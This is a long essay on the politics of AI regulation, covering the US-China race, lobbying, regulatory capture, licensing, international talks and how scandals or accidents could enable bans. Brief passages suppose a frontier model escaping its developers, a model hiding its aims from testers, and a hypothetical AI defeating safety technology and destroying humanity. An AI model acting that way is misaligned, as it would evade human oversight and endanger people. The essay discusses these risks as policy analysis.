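Their proposed treaty mostly tries to replace trust with inspection. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of some near-frontier models in 2025, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, inspectors would track the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues assume that a very worried America and China could persuade or pressure other countries to join. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

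The six-month estimate supports the race argument only against some limits. A country with a six-month lead can't stop for ten years and stay ahead, but it could probably run safety tests that take a few weeks and still be ahead. Disclosure duties would barely reduce the lead.

It's also unclear how committed China is to racing for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that it does not yet appear bent on doing so. They see three dangers for a country that races: a rival might win anyway, the shifting balance of power might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety alone and in cooperation with others, and to avoid provoking a race that isn't fully under way.

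That judgement about Chinese intentions could quickly go out of date. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, describes intense competition between the two countries and cites a forecast that Chinese AI investment would grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. But the forecast covers AI in general, and the money may go to AI for factories, phones and delivery apps, so the figure doesn't refute Rendall and colleagues.

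Chatham House gives two reasons why neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The first is that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. This seems wrong, because a treaty could also constrain a laboratory in Hangzhou, which American law can't reach. The second is that China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential models and training methods. Scher and colleagues would avoid some of this by monitoring chips, but allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would still be a significant concession. Chatham House also lists companies' commercial reasons to resist transparency and limits on capability as a separate barrier, so it doesn't attribute the problem entirely to the race.

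Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one among about five companies and the other between two superpowers. He thinks the superpowers should negotiate arms control, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and that American companies would then have less need to behave ruthlessly. If he's right, campaigners who attack the companies first are working in the wrong order. But the Cold War governments owned the weapons they negotiated over, whereas much of the money at stake in AI belongs to private investors.

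### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Competition has changed the commitments of at least one firm. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

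In the game above, Anthropic went from promising to hold back whatever its rivals did to promising to hold back only when it could do so without falling behind them. This is reasonable for a player who thinks that if one firm pauses, another will simply do the work. But the change is also convenient for Anthropic, because a company has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its freedom to train models, and competition is a more respectable reason to give. Anthropic's rivals include OpenAI and Google, which an American law could have bound along with it, so the revision doesn't show that fear of China compelled the change.

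In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, which is consistent with Anthropic being willing to hold back if other companies did. Anthropic's behaviour when it is clearly ahead would be better evidence, because it could not use a competitor's lead as an excuse.

### China as an argument against rules

People who blame a coalition of officials and firms reply that firms invoke China whenever they want to defeat a rule at home, and so have partly talked governments into the race. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies doing this in 2024. The AI Now Institute traces the China argument back to the mid-2010s and says industry used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill.

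This history supports the coalition view in one respect. People were making the argument years before ChatGPT, and they used it against measures that had little to do with frontier training, although a privacy law might have limited the data available for it. When people make the same argument against whatever rule is proposed, it probably partly reflects their interests. OpenAI has since claimed that national security requires a broader copyright exception for AI training, which would also save it a lot of money.

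The history doesn't show that the China argument defeated any of those measures. Bills on privacy and antitrust had other opponents and problems. AI Now also campaigns against the companies it describes. And a self-interested argument can still be true. A steel company that wants a tariff may be right that a foreign government subsidises its competitors.

In 2026 people cited competition with China to oppose even very mild measures. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, says AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May Trump postponed an executive order that would have let developers submit advanced models for a voluntary government review before release, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, which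 asks some companies to submit models 30 days before release. A voluntary 30-day review would not pause training, and it's hard to see how it could erase a six-month lead. Trump may have worried that the review would become compulsory, but that is a fear of regulation in general rather than of losing to China.

Export controls are the best evidence that the rivalry between states is real. AI Now acknowledges that restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad have left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy, but Washington has kept imposing them. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If the race were only a sales pitch, officials would have little reason to impose these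 losses on American firms.

A limit that binds both countries equally should separate the explanations. It gives neither country an advantage, so someone who opposes American limits only because of China should be willing to accept it, at least if inspectors could verify compliance. After meeting Xi Jinping in China in November 2026, Trump said, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. That objection is about what limits would cost American business, and it would apply even if China obeyed the same ones. But this was one remark to a reporter, and he might have weighed the cost differently if he thought the danger was greater.

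Talk of a race can also help to create one. In the stag hunt, each government will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. When American executives and officials announce that whoever wins AI wins everything, Chinese officials have good reason to lower their estimate. This may help start a race that neither side originally wanted, which would make the firms' argument true.

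### Negotiating abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in which foreign rivalry and domestic interests can both block an agreement. Governments bargain with each other, and each must also get the result past its own legislature, interest groups and voters. Putnam called the set of deals that would survive at home the "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap, so a powerful group that rejects many possible deals narrows what its government can offer abroad.

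Suppose possible limits on AI run from 0, meaning none, to 10, meaning a complete halt. Security officials in the United States and China would accept any limit up to 6 if they could verify it, but American firms and their allies can block anything above 2. The countries can then agree on 2 at most, and better inspection would not raise that limit, because distrust of China isn't what holds it down. If instead firms and voters would accept 6 but mutual suspicion allows only 2, defeating the lobbyists would not raise the limit either.

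The American win-set is narrow because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Presidents can make less formal agreements, but their successors can drop these more easily. Chinese leaders face no such elected legislature, but they still have to satisfy their own security services and companies. Outsiders can't easily tell how narrow either win-set is. Putnam pointed out that negotiators can gain concessions by claiming that domestic constraints limit what they can accept, which gives every government a reason to exaggerate those constraints.

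Domestic politics can also make an agreement easier. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some people already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the foreign pressure helped them win. A Chinese offer to accept inspections could similarly strengthen Americans who want limits on AI, because their opponents could no longer say that China would never agree.

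### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). According to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments did establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

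Neither measure restricts what anyone may train or burdens developers much, so the announcement can't show whether rivalry or domestic resistance would block stricter measures. The dialogue could still affect what each side believes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a trip to China in November that its aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Two governments that run similar tests and see similar results are more likely to agree on how dangerous the systems are.

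Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said that AI needed care but that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the promise Xi and Biden made in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

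There is reason to doubt that the new promise is firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Volny.centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models.

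On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja reported that officials would work out the details of the incident channel within days. By early December, neither side had said whether the channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for an AI hotline between China and the West in a speech in Qatar on 5 December, warning that governments might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack.

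## The case that strict limits would themselves concentrate power

Some critics think strict limits on AI would concentrate power further, whereas people who blame lobbying or the race with China for the lack of limits mostly agree that strict limits would be worth having. Some of these critics say that warnings of human extinction already help the largest AI companies, so campaigners who repeat the warnings are doing the companies' publicity. Others object to the limits themselves, because a licence or a ban gives somebody the authority to decide who may build AI. They expect that authority to protect large firms or to tempt governments into abusing it. If either complaint is right, a movement for strict limits could strengthen the coalition it wants to defeat.

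### Warnings as advertising

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with cigarette companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI executives instead announce that their own products might end civilisation. Kayser-Bril thinks this strategy works because an enormous future danger makes discrimination and deepfakes look small, and lets the people who built the systems claim that only they know how to control them.

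Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them stopped work. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praising the voluntary rules of American companies. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they probably just noticed that the story worked.

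Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collect further ways in which critics think companies gain from talk of extinction. It makes the technology sound powerful, which helps with recruitment and investment. It presents executives to officials as the people who understand the danger. It also lets companies call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. Academics and campaigners can contribute to all this without meaning to. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't trace every claim. Even where companies do benefit, that doesn't prove they warn of extinction for that reason, or that the danger isn't real.

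These critics prefer to regulate harms that already occur, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Their case therefore depends on whether warnings about the future hinder such regulation.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct and test the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, it does so through four effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steering public discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

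Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. This reverses Kayser-Bril's comparison, since it suggests that executives' influence comes from money and doesn't depend on a doomsday story. As for steering the discussion, whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be surprising if the company profited from alarm.

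The best evidence on whether warnings of catastrophic AI risk distract from present harms concerns politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present harms but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, so the warnings did not distract him.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That seems right for the evidence they had, which comes mainly from 2023 and 2024, but they don't measure how much investment the warnings added beyond what ChatGPT attracted. Uuk, a co-author, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter. They concede that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff may have to choose between working on bias and working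 on extinction risk.

Kayser-Bril's European example also has problems. The AI Act as adopted requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and it has a separate category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. If the warnings influenced the Act, they gave the biggest developers extra duties. The fact that nobody who signed the 2023 letter stopped work does not show bad faith either, because firms were racing each other.

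A narrower version of the argument could still be true. Companies might like warnings that lead to meetings and voluntary promises, but dislike the binding rules that sometimes follow. This would explain why investors and executives who oppose AI rules tolerate so much talk of catastrophe in their own industry. If so, the warnings should become quieter, or the proposed remedies vaguer, as a binding law approaches.

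### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for audits, secure premises and compliance staff, and that these cost a hypothetical $20 million a year whatever the developer's size.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of the law | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| Medium | $400 million | $20 million | 5% |
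| Small | $40 million | $20 million | 50% |

The small developer will probably close or sell itself to the large one. If small developers like it would have taken $100 million of profit a year from the large developer, the law leaves the large developer $80 million better off after the cost of complying, even though it can truthfully complain about that cost. The audits would protect it from competition, much as control over airline routes protected established airlines in Stigler's theory of regulation.

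The effect depends on the cost being fixed. An audit fee of 0.1% of revenue would cost the large developer the same $20 million but the small one only $40,000. One of Wei's interviewees pointed out that the effect also matters much less at the frontier, because $20 million is only 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Most of the firms that a fixed cost would ruin are far from the frontier, and rules about advanced AI risk have the least reason to cover them.

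The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers, but it's hard to set the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that any threshold based on a model's characteristics soon goes out of date. He estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. Suppose the law requires a licence for any model as capable as this year's best, which costs $500 million to train. A year later a similar model costs $50 million, and a year after that $5 million. By then the $20 million licence costs four times as much as the training, and the requirement applies to the small firms that were meant to be exempt. A threshold can also fail to cover models built in a new way. Developers built the first reasoning models by adding a large second stage of training to an existing model, and many thresholds written before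 then would not have covered them.

Dean Ball therefore prefers to regulate companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law would still cover a company that spends billions on AI if it changed how it trains, and would not cover a start-up that copies an old model.

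But the start-up may be copying something dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could do so just as well if a company with 12 employees trained it for $5 million. An exemption based on size makes sense only if society has used the intervening two years to protect itself.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes catastrophic misuse seriously but doesn't think anyone can stop capable models from spreading. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner builds her proposal around this gap, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", because defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer helps less against loss of control, because a frontier model could escape its developers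 before the buffer has given defenders any time.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball accepts that frontier AI needs governing. He writes that researchers don't fully understand how the systems work, and that if AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police can't simply investigate each one afterwards. But he objects to putting a single government agency in charge.

Ball expects developers to influence such an agency, often without corruption, because its staff would depend on their expertise. But he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors, and he worries more about others whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and media companies. A central regulator would give them one place to apply pressure, perhaps for a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with the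 profession's work. Professional associations are among the groups Olson found best at organising, so Ball's fear is plausible. In his account, some powerful interests favour restriction, which the usual picture of a state-corporate coalition leaves out. However, a rule that protects lawyers would restrict the sale of legal chatbots without limiting the training of dangerous models.

Ball proposes that the government license several private regulators. Each would publish safety standards and audit its clients once a year, and developers could choose among them or stay out. A developer that joined and met the standards would gain immunity from lawsuits when customers misuse its models, unless it had behaved recklessly or deceitfully. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, the government could revoke that regulator's licence, and all its clients would immediately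 lose their immunity.

Officials might hesitate to carry out this last threat, because if three frontier developers used the same private regulator, punishing it would expose all three to lawsuits over the failings of one. Companies would also very much want immunity, so they could lobby over the scheme itself. Ball recognises that the private regulators would have to recruit from the industry, and suggests making staff sell their shares and capping how many may come from AI companies.

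Ball's scheme also addresses misuse more than loss of control. Developers would stay liable if a model escaped during internal testing, so Ball still relies on the courts for that danger, and his scheme has the same weakness as Dickinson's.

### Spreading the defences instead of the permissions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Ball by also doubting the danger. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. They call catastrophe from an AI pursuing its own aims a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and more research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave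 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which.

They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave. (Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* describes the dispute in Washington over whether American developers may keep publishing them.) Nonproliferation leaves fewer companies in the market, so more products depend on the same few models and one flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers can study the best models closely. And if somebody leaks a model, a society that relied on keeping it secret has no other protection.

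Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from any source. They recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems, better defences against cyberattacks, competition and open-weight models. They accept that the last two would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that defending against a superintelligence would require central control. So they agree with someone like Scher, whose treaty would track every large cluster of chips, that strict limits concentrate power, but they disagree about whether the danger is big enough to justify it.

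In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people not responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect such interventions to escalate, because a government trying to keep capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then approve each new release, and perhaps control where researchers may work. The American government once restricted encryption software as a weapon and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online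 banking.

That history is partly reassuring because the government gave up the powers. Kapoor and Narayanan's other example, the surveillance that arose in response to dynamite terrorism, is a better warning.

Thompson's strongest point is that AI's dangers can surprise even the people who build it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is sensible, but it was possible only because somebody foresaw that attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a political weakness, because it requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and they have seen little of either. This fits Olson's argument, since few people will campaign for a safer power grid. A president can restrict a handful of companies much faster than Congress and the agencies can build resilience.

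These arguments give little support to people who oppose mild rules. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and they think transparency helps whichever view of AI is right. A licensing law that Congress passed after public hearings would not bypass normal lawmaking, though it would meet their other two criteria for extraordinary measures.

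Supporters of licensing had anticipated some of these objections. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested licences only for the riskiest activities, and only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively. Academics, ethics and safety experts and consumer representatives would help write the standards, so that companies didn't write them alone. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, as Stigler would expect of a proposal for licences, but his theory less easily explains the paper's restraint. The safeguards are reasonable but fragile, because a government would probably depend on developers for much of its evidence of danger, which consumer representatives may struggle to challenge.

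Anderljung and colleagues also knew that models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers limited access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues took this as a reason to regulate development, before there is a model to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor take similar facts as a reason not to rely on restrictions at all. A licence could make a company guard its model better, but it wouldn't stop a foreign laboratory from building its own.

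The forum post *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policies may be right anyway, because it would be too dangerous for a country facing an abnormal technology to slow down its own defences.

### Who decides when there is no law

Companies can restrict access to AI models even where no law requires it, although critics of licensing tend to compare it with an open market. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it passed risky requests to a weaker model and told users it had done so. But if it suspected that someone was using Fable's answers to train a rival model, it switched them to the weaker model without telling them. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, researchers accused the company of misleading users, hampering open-source research and centralising power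 in the private sector. Anthropic apologised and changed the policy.

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the problem was less that Anthropic had decided badly than that it had assumed the decision was its to make. This is a good argument against letting companies control access, but it equally supports a public rule, since a regulator would at least answer to a court or a legislature. However, researchers unhappy with one company could take their work to another, while they would have no alternative to a national licensing agency.

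Governments may also take control without a licensing law. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects them to do so on national security grounds whatever campaigners want, and fears that frontier AI will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He would accept security measures that share out some of the power. This makes it as important for campaigners to specify who would enforce a limit, and who could overrule the enforcer, as how strict the limit should be.

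### Telling conviction from interest

The opponents of California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk included people with money at stake, but also scholars and advocates of technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of these scholars and advocates thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its justification seemed so weak to anyone who didn't already share the bill's assumptions. Their account comes from personal experience, not a survey, and they were sceptics in the debate themselves. But if it is even roughly right, part of the resistance to strict limits comes from people who don't believe in the danger, and it would continue without any lobbying.

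One way to tell whether people are arguing from conviction or self-interest is to see whether they also take positions that go against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules and suggest taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism, which a lobbyist for those companies wouldn't do. An executive who says he opposes licences because they hurt start-ups should support a version that exempts start-ups but still applies to his own firm. If he objects to that version too, concern for start-ups was probably not his reason for opposing licences.

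Timing can also help show whether a job shaped someone's opinion. Ball published his case against a central regulator before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so the job can't have produced that opinion, though the opinion may have helped him get the job.

Private records would be better evidence than either. Lawsuits eventually exposed what cigarette companies knew about smoking while they publicly asked for more research. Kayser-Bril has no equivalent documents for AI. Private emails in which executives laughed at the risk of extinction would support him, and ones that showed they were frightened would count heavily against him.

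It would also help if people said in advance what would change their minds. Bristow and colleagues recommend projects in which opponents work together to find and test the factual questions that divide them. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control might agree, for instance, to change his view if a model repeatedly hid its aims from outside testers. A lobbyist could make the same promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing.

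These tests work less well on people whose interests have shaped their beliefs. Engineers who fear AI may leave the companies that build it, so those who stay may sincerely think it safe. Their sincerity doesn't make them right, but it affects what campaigners should do, since a good experiment might persuade a sceptical professor and pressure on a company's profits won't.

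## The case that the coalition can be split or outvoted

A law can pass without persuading its opponents if voters care so much that politicians stop listening to those opponents, or if the opponents fall out with one another. People who hope for this accept that officials and firms often block limits together, but they think a movement can sometimes win.

### When voters are watching

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, sums up his theory in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when deciding how to vote. Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. A takeover can undo agreements between managers and workers, but few voters follow takeover law and parties gain little by taking it up, so managers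 tend to get the rules they want. He calls this quiet politics and contrasts it with the "noisy politics" of executive pay (Culpepper, 2012).

According to the abstract of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the book in which both chapters appear, managers' influence comes less from campaign donations than from skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, which work best when nobody else is paying attention. Wei's interviewees also mentioned donations less often than any other channel of influence. If Culpepper is right, the large political funds that AI investors have set up may partly be a sign of weakness, since a company that can settle a matter privately has less need to fight elections.

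Voters can tell pollsters they want AI regulated and still vote on other issues, such as the price of food. Culpepper told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, that large majorities favour some regulation of AI but have not got any meaningful regulation. Like Stigler, he thinks voters follow only a few issues, which can explain this gap even if no one has deceived them.

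Public attention doesn't guarantee victory over business either. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how united Swiss businesses lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on an inheritance tax. Business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, newspapers repeated this, and opinion turned against the tax. Warnings that regulation would give China the lead in AI could work the same way.

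### What a scandal can do

Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, think corporate scandals are one of the few things that reliably draw public attention to a dull subject. In the interview with Gultasli, Culpepper gives the example of American meat. Between 1880 and 1900 legislators proposed around 200 food hygiene laws, and all failed. In 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, and federal regulation followed.

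The two researchers described a more recent case in a podcast interview, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026). In 2010 Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. Senator Carl Levin read out Goldman Sachs emails at a televised hearing, in which staff disparaged investments they were selling to the bank's own clients. Republican resistance collapsed within days. According to Culpepper, Republican senators disliked the bill as much as before but didn't want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

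A scandal helps most when a bill already exists. In June 2013, the EU was debating its data protection regulation, and lobbyists were filling it with exceptions, when Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies worked with American and British intelligence agencies. The European Parliament could respond by toughening the regulation. American officials had only begun to discuss a bill of their own, and by the time they finished, the anger had faded and the companies had weakened the proposal.

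Some scandals achieve little. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning news outlets blamed weak regulation, right-leaning ones blamed the dishonesty of its founder, a large donor to the Democrats, and Americans ended up divided over the remedy. Evidence that Exxon had understood climate change since the 1970s didn't persuade Republicans, who had already made up their minds about climate policy. An AI scandal would therefore probably achieve more if it came before voters had divided over AI along party lines.

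Culpepper and Lee also ran experiments in surveys with nearly 70,000 respondents, giving some of them published articles about real scandals to read. The articles generally raised support for regulating companies. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to be especially persuasive, but they made little difference. The experiments measured what people wanted after reading an article, not whether it changed how they voted. Lee also concedes that the average effect of all scandals might be small. He and Culpepper looked for cases that show reform is possible, so the successes they found don't show how likely it is.

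Companies also recover from political defeats. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed five years later. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, tried to prevent this kind of weakening in California. After companies set about weakening the privacy law he had won there in 2018, he put a stricter one to a referendum, with a clause that let legislators strengthen it but not weaken it. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020. Technology companies then promoted milder laws in other states.

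Culpepper calls scandals "temporary punctuations within a broader equilibrium of business dominance". A temporary break in that dominance may be enough for a disclosure law, which remains useful even if companies later weaken it. A lapse would do much more damage to a ban on frontier training, because a developer might need only one to build the system the ban was meant to prevent.

### A short list of companies

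Olson thought five firms could organise more easily than 300 million people, but a government can also watch five firms more easily than five thousand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about hardware. The large chip clusters that Scher and colleagues would monitor are hard to hide, partly because they use a lot of electricity. Officials can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, which they can't easily do with algorithms. A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the supply of the lithography machines used to make chips, so a government that can regulate those companies has some control over everyone who buys from them.

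*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but no comparable company could stop deepfakes, because anonymous users make them. The study looked at reports of self-driving incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, three of them fatal crashes. It found no clear change, and suggests that companies reacted so fast that the shock and the response fell in the same six-month period. That is plausible for Uber, but three crashes are a small sample, and the figures would look much the same if the crashes had made no difference.

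The advantage may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually make their own chips, and that dangerous AI might come to need fewer of them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a developer could release a catastrophically dangerous model, after which restraining the developer would achieve little. He recommends acting soon to keep the option of restraint open, which he thinks would take a relatively small sacrifice today. If he is right, dispersing chips and models could leave nobody able to stop AI development, even though people who worry about concentrated power usually want to disperse it.

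A government that can find the companies may still be unwilling to restrain them. Culpepper describes how Ireland built its economy around American technology firms, so every Irish government, regardless of party, has had to consider their demands.

Rival firms may not defend each other. When David Cameron's government decided to impose structural reforms on British banks after the financial crisis, the large banks stopped fighting for their common interests because each worried about its own business. That gave the government a chance to play them off against one another. Culpepper thinks dividing firms is becoming easier, because business associations have weakened and giants such as Google and Amazon increasingly lobby alone.

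The banks split after the government had made clear that reform was coming, so the split can't explain the government's decision. AI companies might similarly stay united against regulation in general, then quarrel over the details once they expected a law to pass. A rule on audits or open-weight models could divide them because it would affect each company differently, but a halt to frontier training would threaten all of them and would probably reunite them.

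### Using accidents to win a ban

Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident could overcome two of the obstacles they see to a worldwide ban. It could convince people that the danger is real, and it could give governments something obvious to agree on, such as forbidding the capability that caused it. Bigger accidents are less likely to happen but more likely to lead to a ban, unless they leave nobody alive to pass one. For an accident to lead to a ban, AI must clearly have caused it, and it mustn't look like human error or a bug that the developer can fix. A near-accident might be enough.

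Their precedents include the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. They say that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since then, although the accident injured no one. (Georgia has added two reactors to an existing plant.) They also give counterexamples. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet governments ban neither cars nor most of the devices that pollute. Airships and reactors also had substitutes, since travellers could take aeroplanes and utilities could burn coal or gas. It's much less clear what a company or an army would use in place of frontier AI.

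Cappelen and colleagues illustrate their argument with a story. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. The disaster might have led to a ban, but because it is prevented, nobody restricts AI research. By 2040, developers have built a stronger system that gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity.

They conclude that safety research has a hidden downside, and recommend what they call accident leveraging. When an accident or near-accident happens, they say, people who want a ban should push very hard to turn it into a ban, and should hold the whole industry responsible rather than blame a few bad actors. That is in some tension with Culpepper's advice. He told Gultasli that well-known executives such as Sam Altman help to mobilise people because they put a face on an abstract problem. FTX shows the drawback of focusing on individuals, since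 many Americans decided that the problem was one dishonest man.

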